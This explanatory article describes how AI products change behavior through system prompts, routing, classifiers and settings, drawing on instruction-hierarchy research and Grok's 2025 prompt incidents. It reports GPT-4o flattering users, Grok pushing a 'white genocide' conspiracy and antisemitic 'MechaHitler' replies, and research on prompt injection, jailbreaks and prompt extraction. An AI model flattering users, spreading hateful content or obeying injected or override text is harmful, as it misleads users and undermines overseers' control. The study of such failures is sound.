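# How AI products change behavior through system prompts, filters and settings without a new model version

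## The parts of an AI product that decide an answer

An AI product such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok consists of a language model and the software a company has built around it. The model's weights are numbers set by training, and they stay fixed until the developer retrains or replaces the model. Everything else that shapes an answer belongs to the product layer: standing instructions that users rarely see, stored facts about the user, tools such as web search, default settings, filters, and rules that send some messages to one model and some to another. A company can edit most of this in hours without changing the name users see. In May 2025, an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok, which soon began answering questions about baseball and video games with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, as Newsday (2025) reported.

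The model name is the label a user picks from a menu, such as "GPT-4o" or "Claude Opus 4.6". Software sends a similar label, the model identifier, when it calls a model through an API (the interface by which one program sends requests to another). People choose, test and complain about models by name. The main question is therefore what a model name fixes and what can change while the name stays the same.

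Lawyers also need to know where a model ends and the system around it begins, because the EU's AI Act puts different duties on those who provide each. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy documents for definitions, found the boundary blurred in most of them, and proposed their own. They define a model as the trained parameters, or weights, plus the architecture needed to run them. A system is one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects the pieces. The instructions, the settings and any database the product searches therefore fall outside the model. Filters are harder to classify because a list of banned words contains nothing trained, but many filters are small neural networks, which count as additional models inside the same system.

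### From the screen to the weights and back

When someone sends a question in a chat app, the app's software puts a system prompt in front of it. The system prompt is a block of standing instructions from the provider or the app's developer, and the model processes it and the question as one continuous text. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of prompts from four community collections, found mostly operational instructions on how to call tools, format output, and treat files and code. Safety and refusal rules took up a smaller share. Breunig counted 16,739 words in a Claude prompt that leaked in May 2025 and found that nearly 80% of the prompt concerned tools. The rest included small fixes, such as an instruction to number the letters of a word before counting them.

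The software then adds what it has stored about the user (saved preferences, a memory of earlier chats) and a list of tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as web search, a calendar or a place to run code. The model writes a call to the tool, and the software runs it and adds the result to the conversation. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) surveyed the documentation of eight AI platforms and serving stacks. According to OpenAI's documentation, once a developer has switched web search on, the model decides from the input whether to use it. Two users of the same product can therefore get answers based on quite different evidence, since one answer may draw on this morning's news while the other relies on what the model learned in training.

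During a conversation, the software may add further text that the user did not write, called an injected instruction. When the model works as an agent, taking many steps by itself, a program called the harness supplies the tools, manages the conversation history and sets the defaults.

The next part is routing, in which software decides which model will answer. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered both a fast model and a slower one for harder problems. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's launch document, describes a router that chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". After a user reached a usage limit, "mini" versions of the models handled further requests. OpenAI also kept training the router on live signals, including how often users switched models by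 hand, so the routing rule could change without anyone rewriting it. Switching models because a safety check has flagged the request is called fallback.

Settings affect how the chosen model answers. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each next word or word fragment, and reasoning effort controls how much reasoning the model does before it answers. Because chance usually plays some part, the same request can produce different wording, or a different answer, the second time.

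A safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model, may score the request or the answer for risk before the text reaches the screen. A high score triggers a block, a warning or a switch to another model.

According to *AI Assurance* (2026), a question to a business application often passes through several model calls: one runs a safety check, one classifies what the user wants, one rewrites the query, one generates an answer from retrieved documents, and one formats the answer. Each call has its own prompt, so the path just described runs several times for a single reply.

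### A notation for the path

Let θ stand for the weights, s for the system prompt, m for injected text and memory, T for the tools, x for the conversation as the user sees it, and d for the settings. The model draws its answer y at random from a probability distribution:

y ~ p_θ(y | s, m, T, x; d)

Everything between the bar and the semicolon reaches the model as text to read. The settings d stand apart because they mostly govern how the software runs the model. A rule r chooses θ from the weights the provider has available. A classifier c gives the request and answer together a score c(x, y), and the user sees y only if that score stays below a threshold τ. The chance that a request runs into a block is the total probability of all the answers that score too high:

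P(block) = Σ p_θ(y | s, m, T, x; d), summed over every y with c(x, y) ≥ τ

The configuration is the list of eight entries (θ, s, m, T, d, r, c, τ). It excludes the conversation x, which the user writes and which changes with every message. A model name refers, at best, only to θ, as does a model card, the short document that a developer publishes about a trained model.

The eight entries depend on one another. A prompt that works well has usually been adjusted many times for one set of weights, and *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that it carries undocumented assumptions about that model's output. If the weights change but the prompt doesn't, the model may follow the same instruction more or less strictly than before. Testing θ or s alone therefore provides little information about how the two work together.

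### Who can edit which part

Four parties shape the configuration. The model developer trains the weights. A host, which may also be the model developer, runs the model and sells access to it. An app developer builds a product on top. The user writes messages and can usually change a few preferences. Sometimes one company is the model developer, host and app developer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, and then it controls nearly everything. In other products, control is split. For example, a bank's assistant may run on a model that one company trained and another hosts, under a prompt that the bank wrote.

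When several parties write instructions for a model, the product needs an order of precedence. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" with the model provider's baseline rules at the top, the app developer's instructions beneath them and the user's preferences at the bottom. OpenAI trains its models to follow such an order, which it calls the chain of command. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), developers and users cannot override some rules, but many others are defaults that either may override. The people writing one layer often cannot read the others. If a model ignores a developer's instruction, the cause may be a conflicting higher-level rule that the provider has never disclosed.

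| Part | Symbol | Who can edit it | Rough time for an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | θ | Model developer; anyone with a copy, if the weights are public | Weeks to months to train; about a day to restore an older version |
| System prompt | s | Model developer in its own apps; app developer in theirs | Hours or less |
| Injected text, memory | m | Whoever runs the app; the user, for saved preferences | Hours or less |
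| Tools | T | App developer; the user, where the app offers switches | Hours for a description, longer for a new tool |
| Settings | d | Host or app developer; the user, for some | Hours or less |
| Routing rule | r | Host or whoever runs the app | Hours, or continuous if the router keeps learning |
| Safety classifier | c | Model developer, host or app developer | Days or more to train a new one |
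| Threshold | τ | Whoever runs the classifier | Hours or less |

Most of these times are order-of-magnitude estimates, which assume that changing a line of text or a number in a configuration file takes little work. For the weights and the system prompt, OpenAI has published timings from April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and the new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the rollout on Friday, April 25, concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should, and changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began to restore the previous weights, which took about 24 hours.

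Making new weights takes even longer. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly the first year after launch, or about one every ten weeks, each with new post-training (the later stage of training that teaches a model how to respond). Training a model from scratch is slower still. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that training time for the most advanced language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects training runs to reach nine months by around 2027 and sees little economic sense in longer ones.

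App developers have built their software so that they can change its behavior without redeploying code. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a system in which engineers ship changes to prompts, document retrieval and workflow as configuration updates.

Speed also decides where a provider makes a fix first. Breunig compared the system prompts of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and found that the newer prompt no longer included the older one's small fixes, yet the new model still got the letter-counting question right. He infers that post-training had built those fixes into the model. One informal trial is weak evidence, but it is plausible that a provider changes the system prompt right away and trains the same behavior into the weights in the next training round.

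From outside, it is hard to tell a change in the system prompt s from a change in the model's weights θ. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) gives the wording before and after OpenAI's Sunday-night edit. The older prompt told ChatGPT to adapt to the user's tone and preference as a conversation went on. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had publicly blamed that prompt for the flattery. In a fuller account a few days later, OpenAI attributed it to training, where several changes had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Both s and θ changed within four days under the name GPT-4o, and no user could have told which was responsible.

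### One name, different answers

An invented example shows the two effects separately. A chain of hardware stores runs a help assistant on a rented model, "Model A", and a customer asks how to get black mold off a bathroom ceiling. The system prompt s instructs the model to give complete household advice with safety warnings. The answer recommends diluted bleach, gloves and an open window, and includes a warning not to mix bleach with ammonia because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. The classifier c, which detects dangerous chemistry, scores this answer 0.35 because it mentions the gas. The score is below the threshold τ of 0.5, so the customer sees the answer.

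Now the chain changes only s, adding a line that asks for no more than thirty words and a mention of the store's own mold spray. The same question now gets a different answer, which tells the customer to spray the product on, wait ten minutes and wipe. The new answer leaves out both the bleach and the warning. The distribution p_θ(y | s, m, T, x; d) has changed because s has changed, although every number in θ is the same.

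Suppose instead that the chain keeps the old s and lowers τ from 0.5 to 0.3. The model writes the same answer as before, but its score of 0.35 is no longer below the threshold, so the customer sees a message that the assistant cannot help with this request. If seven in ten of the model's possible answers include the warning about gas and score 0.35, and the rest score 0.1, then P(block) rises from 0 to 0.7. A customer who asks again may well get an answer. Both customers would report that Model A had got worse, although nobody had changed the model in either case.

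In the invented store, the model name referred to one set of weights. In ChatGPT, the weights behind the name GPT-4o changed over five updates. According to Schmalbach's survey, Google's API offers both stable identifiers, whose weights usually don't change, and a "latest" alias that moves to each new release. Names can also distinguish models by who may use them. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 with the same capabilities, but made Mythos 5.2 available only to organizations that Anthropic has verified.

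Products that use the same model name can also have different system prompts at the same time. Anthropic's apps start every conversation with a system prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, updates to that prompt do not apply to the API, where developers write their own.

That split between app and API makes a useful test, and *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) ran a similar one on Grok 4. The researchers had the model score a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science, with a high score meaning approval. They repeated the request many times because a single randomly sampled answer would have proved little. In October 2025 the scores in the web app ranged from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33.2. Two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75, with a mean of 71.0, though xAI had documented no change of version. The mean through the API was 24.8 both times, which suggests that the weights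 behind the API had not changed and points to the web app's product layer. It is less certain which part of that layer changed. The evidence for the system prompt is a post Musk shared on November 7, which cited people inside xAI about an update to Grok's prompts. A router that had begun to send web traffic to different weights would have produced the same pattern.

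## How a system prompt steers a model, and how reliably

Before the model processes a conversation, the software runs it through a chat template, a fixed pattern that turns the system prompt and all other messages into one sequence of tokens (the words and word fragments a model works with). The template places special tokens around each message to mark whether it came from the system prompt, the user, the model or a tool. Some templates lack a marker for the system prompt. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) note in *How Language Models Choose Sides* that the template for Google's Gemma 3, for example, has no system role and joins the system text to the user's message.

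A model learns through training how to treat text marked as a system prompt. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI argued that models often gave a developer's system prompt no more priority than text from a user or a stranger's web page, which let attackers override it. They proposed a hierarchy in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks anything a tool returns. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into pieces at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. In one of their examples, the system prompt asks for the main verbs in a passage, and the passage tells the model to print a greeting.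 The correct answer lists the verbs in that command.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way. Its defense against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which are messages meant to get around a model's safety training, rose by more than 30% even though the training data contained none. The model also began to refuse some harmless requests. They compared the approach to an operating system, which gives some programs more privileges than others. But a trained ranking only makes the wrong answer less likely and can't block it every time, as an operating system does with a forbidden command.

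The model then writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it. Leaving out the other entries of the configuration, the probability of an answer y is a product:

p_θ(y | s, x) = p_θ(y₁ | s, x) · p_θ(y₂ | s, x, y₁) · p_θ(y₃ | s, x, y₁, y₂) · …

The system prompt s appears in every factor. It also affects later tokens indirectly, through the tokens already written. For example, a line in s may make an answer more likely to open like a sales pitch, and an answer that opens that way will probably continue that way.

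### Why one sentence affects subjects it never mentions

That formula does not limit the effect of a sentence in s to the sentence's topic. The model learned from text in which qualities occur together (experts tend to explain at length, for example), so an instruction about one quality can shift others. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured this for twelve style words common in chatbot research. The researchers added one word at a time to the prompts of three models and had one of them, Qwen3-8B, compare each answer with the answer to a neutral prompt. Answers written under "concise" won only 25.6% of the time on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness, where 50% would mean no difference. The judge was a small model that may rate longer answers as more expert, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

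Adding a second instruction to restore a quality the first had weakened sometimes made the first less effective. When Cho and colleagues asked Llama 3, a Meta model, to be expert as well as concise, its win rate on expertise rose from 28% to 71%, but its win rate on concision fell from 81% to 48%. The second instruction weakened the original style in two of the five pairs they tried.

Facts about the user can spread in the same way. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, tested whether it matters if such a fact appears in the system prompt or in the user's message. They used six commercial models and 50 demographic descriptions covering religion, politics, health, union membership and other traits. In one condition, the system prompt identified the user as, say, a Christian. In another, the user wrote "I am a Christian." The model then wrote 200 words about each of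 the 50 groups, and a classifier scored how negative each text was.

Let n_ij be the negative score of the description of group j written for audience i. The bias for group j is the gap between its worst and best treatment:

B_j = max_i n_ij − min_i n_ij

If the model describes a group equally negatively to everyone, the bias for that group is zero. The researchers averaged B_j over all groups and subtracted the user-message average from the system-prompt average. A positive difference means that system prompts produced more bias than user messages did.

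| Developer | Smaller model | Difference | Larger model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | −0.003 | GPT-4o | 0.127 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.335 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.197 |

Five of the six models showed more bias with the system prompt, and each developer's larger model showed a wider gap than its smaller one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as defenders of an unjust status quo when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, and as people without courage when it identified the user as a nationalist. When the same identities came from the user, the two descriptions were nearly the same and fairly neutral.

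Neumann and colleagues also had the models rank four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants and disaster relief. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ. When there are no ties, this is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in reverse order, divided by the total number of pairs. In one transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, B, C, D when the user said they were Black, and A, C, B, D when that information was in the system prompt. One of the six pairs was reversed, so τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The second answer also imitated Black American speech. Stating the identity outright in the system prompt moved rankings further from the baseline than stating it in the user's message did, in every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku.

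However, the two conditions differed in more than position. The system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that stayed true to the user's identity, and the user's message did not, so that extra sentence may explain some of the gap. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that a line about the audience changes how a model describes other people than that its position alone does.

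### Conflicting findings, conflicting instructions

Researchers disagree about how dependable system prompts are. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann and colleagues started from 923 records, read 373 papers in full and kept 287 from 2022 to 2025. They recorded each paper's claims about what system-level instructions achieve and whether each claim was favorable or critical. The claims fell under eight goals. Six concern the system's behavior: alignment with the values of the people responsible for it, accessibility to non-programmers, adaptability, performance, stability and security. The other two, implementation and auditability, concern writing, maintaining and checking the prompt itself.

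On alignment, some papers report that stating values explicitly reduces unsafe answers. Others find that models follow values from their training, such as helpfulness, more reliably than values a user defines, or that system prompts introduce bias. Findings on stability also conflict. Several papers report that explicit priorities keep behavior consistent, while others report that models drift over long conversations, change their answers when the order of instructions changes, and sometimes follow a lower-ranked instruction more reliably than a higher-ranked one. The review later questions policies that treat a prompt's text as evidence of behavior. It collects claims without pooling effect sizes, and it gives a result on a 2023 model the same weight as one on a 2025 model.

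Differences between models could explain much of the disagreement. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations in scenarios where a user's request conflicted with the system prompt. The models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average, compared with 96.6% when there was no conflict. GPT 5.4 scored 98.3%, while Qwen 3 235B, an open-weight model, scored 60.4%. Compliance also varied with the type of rule. Models stayed within an allowed topic in 97.1% of cases but obeyed a ban on all tools in only 53.2%.

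Wording also affected compliance. When McCauley and colleagues added an instruction to ignore attempts to override a plain rule, average compliance on the same test cases rose from 78.3% to 93.2%. It fell to 85.0% when they also prescribed the exact refusal, but that version was harder to pass because the model had to both keep the rule and produce the refusal as written. Prompt authors can therefore improve compliance considerably by anticipating override attempts, though more for some models than for others.

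A model may often follow the system prompt over a conflicting user message because it prefers that particular instruction, not because it gives system prompts priority. Balp-Straffon and colleagues controlled for this with 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON (a format for structured data) or in plain prose. They tested each pair with the instructions split between the system prompt and the user's message, and again with both in the user's message. Gemma 4 31B followed an instruction 45 percentage points more often when it came from the system prompt. Llama 3.1 8B followed it 29 points less often, and obeyed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts. All eight models followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict, so difficulty does not explain these results.

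Scores fall further when the system prompt and the user ask for entirely different tasks. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), six models produced exactly the answer the system prompt required in only 9.7% to 55.0% of cases before extra training. These low scores overstate how often the models disregarded the ranking, because many models picked the right task but did it badly. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) separates three kinds of failure: the model's written reasoning misses an instruction, the reasoning ranks the instructions wrongly, or the reasoning is right but the final answer doesn't follow it. In the goal-conflict study's analysis of answers that matched neither task, the third kind was the most common for nearly all the models.

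### Long prompts

Even without a hostile user, a prompt can fail because it contains too many rules. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once, such as words to include or a required number of paragraphs. By 80 rules, no model produced an answer that satisfied them all. This is a strict standard, since a model that followed each rule 97% of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all 80 in about 9% of answers (0.97⁸⁰ ≈ 0.09). At 160 rules, moving them between the system prompt and the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to the fifth.

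Compliance starts to decline well before a prompt reaches 80 constraints. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that nearly all the models tested did worse once a prompt held more than 15. Compliance also depended on a constraint's position in the list, and Claude and Gemini models followed later constraints better than earlier ones. Reordering the rules in a prompt can therefore change which ones take effect.

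Some instructions also conflict in ways their writer may not notice. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) describes an answer by GPT-5-mini to a prompt with eight instructions. The model followed the instruction to use JSON, which made it impossible to follow four others that depended on text formatting or letter case. Nothing in the answer indicated these failures. A provider that adds one line about format may therefore disable older ones without knowing it.

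Models also follow rules less reliably when they have a task to do. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tested three models on more than 8,000 prompts and found that compliance with formatting rules fell by 2% to 21% when the model also had to do another task. Compliance fell most for instructions about how to end an answer. Emphasizing the rule and repeating it at the end of the prompt brought compliance back to between 90% and 100%, but this became unreliable when several rules applied together.

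### Prompt edits as quick repairs

Providers still edit the system prompt when something goes wrong, because they can change it sooner than the weights. In the sycophancy episode of April 2025, OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt "to mitigate much of the negative impact quickly" before it began restoring the old weights. The flattering weights therefore ran under a corrected prompt for some hours. OpenAI's account includes no measurements from that period, so we have only the company's word for how much the edit helped. McLaughlin, whom Willison quotes, called the edit an "antidote", but OpenAI replaced the weights anyway.

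OpenAI traced the flattery to a training reward added in the GPT‑4o update, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. A new system prompt could discourage flattery but could not reverse what that reward had taught the model, which explains why OpenAI rolled back the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the episode, still lists system prompts beside training techniques among the steps planned after the rollback.

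In one case from 2026, the system prompt and the model's weights both contributed to the same habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models had begun to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so it mentioned goblins at roughly 78 times the rate of all other responses.

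The Nerdy prompt explained only part of this. While training the model to adopt that personality, OpenAI had unknowingly given high rewards to creature metaphors, and the habit spread to answers written without the prompt. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.5 never had the personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 because its training had started before anyone found the cause.

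OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a habit of mentioning goblins. Retraining would have taken too long, so OpenAI added a line to Codex's instructions forbidding this. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the line also bans raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that encouraged the habit and filtered the creature words out of the data. It also published a command that starts Codex without the ban for users who want the goblins back, which suggests that the line suppresses the habit without removing it. OpenAI gives no figures on how well the line works.

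### What a prompt edit can and cannot change

Editing a system prompt can quickly change a model's tone, response length, stated opinions, tool use and the subjects it will discuss, if the model follows the instruction. The edit can also supply information the model lacks, such as today's date or a store's prices, but it cannot remove what the model learned in training. A fix in one app's prompt applies only to that app, so developers who use the same model through an API will still see the old behavior unless they add their own instruction against it. An edit can also affect subjects that aren't mentioned in it, so a provider that tests only the behavior it meant to change will miss these side effects.

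Firmer wording does not always make a model more likely to follow its system prompt. Balp-Straffon and colleagues phrased system prompts with more authority, which raised compliance by 27 percentage points in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B. Yet a simple classifier could predict which of the conflicting instructions Llama would follow from its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The classifier was 97% accurate, compared with 80% when predicting from the type and style of the instructions alone. On four of the conflicts, the researchers raised compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53% by adding a fixed set of numbers to those activations. They could do this because they ran the model themselves, whereas a developer who uses a model through an API can usually change only the prompt's wording and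 a few settings.

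## Grok's system prompt changes in 2025

Grok is both an app and an account on X, the social network that Musk owns. On X, users tag @grok under a post and the bot answers in public, often in fewer than 450 characters. The X bot has its own system prompt. Because anyone can read the replies, users caught several bad prompt edits within hours or days, and xAI had to explain them publicly.

### February: criticism of Musk and Trump

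xAI released Grok 3 on February 17, 2025. Within days, users were posting screenshots in which it said that Trump and Musk deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI and its head of engineering, called this a "really terrible and bad failure". According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), xAI added a line to the prompt that kept Grok from commenting on death penalty cases, and promised a permanent fix once it had found the cause.

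Another new line, which attracted more attention, was "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." According to a Business Insider account reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, users found the instruction in Grok's reasoning, which they had set to display, after asking who spread the most disinformation on X. The instruction only partly worked, since Grok still named Musk as a "notable contender".

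Babuschkin confirmed the edit on Sunday, February 23. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes him as saying an employee pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee came from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reversed the edit as soon as users pointed it out. Grok 3 had been released six days earlier, so its prompt contained the line for six days at most. The Decoder also reported that a review before a larger update had missed the line. If so, xAI had a review process that failed, whereas Babuschkin's remark suggests that the employee bypassed any review.

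Babuschkin presented the discovery as a sign of openness because xAI did not stop users from extracting the prompt. The Decoder pointed out that the prompt contained an instruction never to display it, which Babuschkin said was meant to keep prompt text out of ordinary answers. Outsiders could check the February edit only because Grok's reasoning happened to repeat it and an executive then confirmed it.

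In April, The Decoder asked Grok 2 and Grok 3 the same question again. Both now answered that it was hard to identify the biggest spreader of misinformation, and rephrasing the question made no difference. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI maintained it had not changed the prompt. The Decoder suspected that further training or an adjustment to output probabilities had changed the answers. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to the suggestion that xAI should disclose such controls too. Grok also draws on web pages and X posts that change every day, so different search results could have softened the answers without any edit.

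### May 14: "white genocide"

On May 14, 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, under X posts about other subjects. Users had asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, how much a baseball player had earned and what happened in a wrestling match, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, was the first to document the pattern. CNBC then reproduced it from several X accounts, which ruled out faked screenshots and a single odd answer.

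xAI responded on the night of Thursday, May 15. In the statement, which Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* quotes, the company said that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated xAI's policies. xAI did not quote the instruction or name the person who wrote it.

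A version of the wording circulated, but it came from Grok, and a model can repeat its prompt accurately or make up something plausible. Grok's accounts of its instructions also conflicted. In several replies, it wrote that it had been instructed to treat white genocide as real, but when CNBC asked whether anyone had programmed it to promote the idea, it answered that no one had.

The pattern of replies is better evidence. Golbeck, a University of Maryland professor who tried the bot, told Newsday that it gave the same answer whatever she wrote. She concluded that someone had hard-coded the response and mistakenly made it appear too often. An instruction in the system prompt could produce the same pattern if its author had not limited it to relevant questions.

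xAI gave a start time for the edit but no end time. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that the replies ceased within a few hours and that someone deleted many of them. Newsday found that they had apparently stopped by Thursday. The edit therefore probably ran for less than a day.

Gizmodo suspected that Musk himself was responsible for the change but acknowledged that it had no proof. The day before, he had shared a post claiming that each white cross along a South African road stood for a murdered white farmer. When users asked Grok whether this was true, it answered that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race. Gizmodo also considered it possible that employees had seen Grok contradict Musk and made the change without him.

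xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, since whoever made this edit had got around the existing process. And it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that its automated systems missed.

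On May 15, Grok's answers also cast doubt on whether the Nazis had murdered about six million Jews. The Decoder suggested that this might be a side effect of the unauthorized prompt, which reportedly included an instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives" in general. That would fit the experiments in which an instruction about one quality shifted others, but the only source for the prompt's wording is Grok itself. By May 21, Grok was using mainstream academic sources to answer questions about the Holocaust and South Africa.

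### July 6 to 8: two sets of instructions

In June 2025, Grok's reply to a user included the claim that right-wing political violence in the United States tends to be more deadly, which several studies support. Musk said Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On July 4 he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".

The published prompt changed over that holiday weekend, according to Czopek's (2025) review of the year's Grok incidents for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The New York Times later dated the edit to July 6. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI risks to the public, dated it to Monday, July 7, in an interview for *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). One new line told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Another told it not to "shy away from making claims which are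 politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. The July version strengthened an existing instruction, since the prompt from about two months earlier had already warned against automatically deferring to mainstream authority or media.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated what it called an "upstream code path", software that helps prepare the input to the X bot. The next day the bot praised Hitler as the figure best suited to deal with "anti-white hate", linked Jewish surnames to extremism and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game villain. xAI switched it off at about 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. That evening the Grok account announced action to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests a filter on outgoing replies. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that xAI also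 removed the published line on politically incorrect claims that day.

Four days later, xAI blamed different lines. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation that the update had reactivated old code, which added outdated instructions to the bot's input. xAI then ran ablations, tests that remove one piece at a time to see whether the problem remains, and identified three of the old lines as responsible.

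| Instruction in force on July 8 | Origin | In the published prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased | Prompt edit of July 6 | Yes |
| Don't avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated | Prompt edit of July 6 | Yes; removed on July 8 |
| Tell it like it is, and don't fear offending the politically correct | Old code, July 7; blamed by xAI | No |
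| Match the tone, context and language of the post | Old code, July 7; blamed by xAI | No |
| Reply like a human and keep it engaging | Old code, July 7; blamed by xAI | No |

xAI described how the three lines worked together. The instructions to match the tone of a post and keep the reply engaging led the bot to go along with what other people in the thread had written, including hate speech, when it should have refused. A user who wanted an antisemitic reply could get one by starting an antisemitic thread. Musk had given a similar explanation on July 9, when he wrote that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts".

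Willison (2025), a programmer who follows system prompts on his blog, first guessed that the July 6 lines were at fault. After xAI's statement, he searched the history of its published prompts and did not find the instructions it blamed. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* had also traced the episode to the published lines. Readers of the repository could see a politically charged edit followed two days later by politically extreme output, and they inferred that the edit was the cause. If xAI is right, the instructions that mattered were in software that outsiders could not see.

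xAI's account is just as hard to verify, since it did not release the results of its ablations. It also did not mention the published line on politically incorrect claims, which was in force for at least part of the same 16 hours. Separating the two would take four tests: with both sets of instructions, with each set alone, and with neither. If the antisemitic replies appeared only when both sets were present, then removing either would have stopped them, and a test that removed only the old lines would make those lines look like the whole cause. xAI did put the published line back within about a week, which is what one would expect from a company that believed its own findings. But Musk wanted a less "woke" Grok in any case.

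The promises xAI made in May did little to prevent this. The company had begun to publish its prompts, but the harmful text entered through other code. The company says it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8, but the bot stayed online for at least three more hours, until after 3 p.m. In July, xAI again promised to publish the bot's new prompt. It also said it had deleted the old instructions, rebuilt the system around the bot, and added monitoring and pre-release checks.

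### Was the model to blame?

xAI also stated that the cause of the July 8 posts was independent of the underlying language model. On July 12, the day the statement appeared, Musk wrote that it was surprisingly hard to keep Grok from being either too "woke" or "MechaHitler". He had spent several hours on the problem with the system prompt, he said, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Maginative (2025) reprints the post, in which he expected xAI's next foundation model, V7, to do much better.

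These claims are compatible because they answer different questions. xAI was explaining why the bot's behavior changed on the night of July 7. If the weights stayed the same and the added text was new, then the text caused the change. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* similarly argues against explanations based on training data, since a gradual drift toward hateful text could not make a chatbot so antisemitic after a single update. xAI also says that no other service using its models was affected. This supports its account, but less strongly than it seems to, because those services do not reply in X threads where people are trying to provoke the bot.

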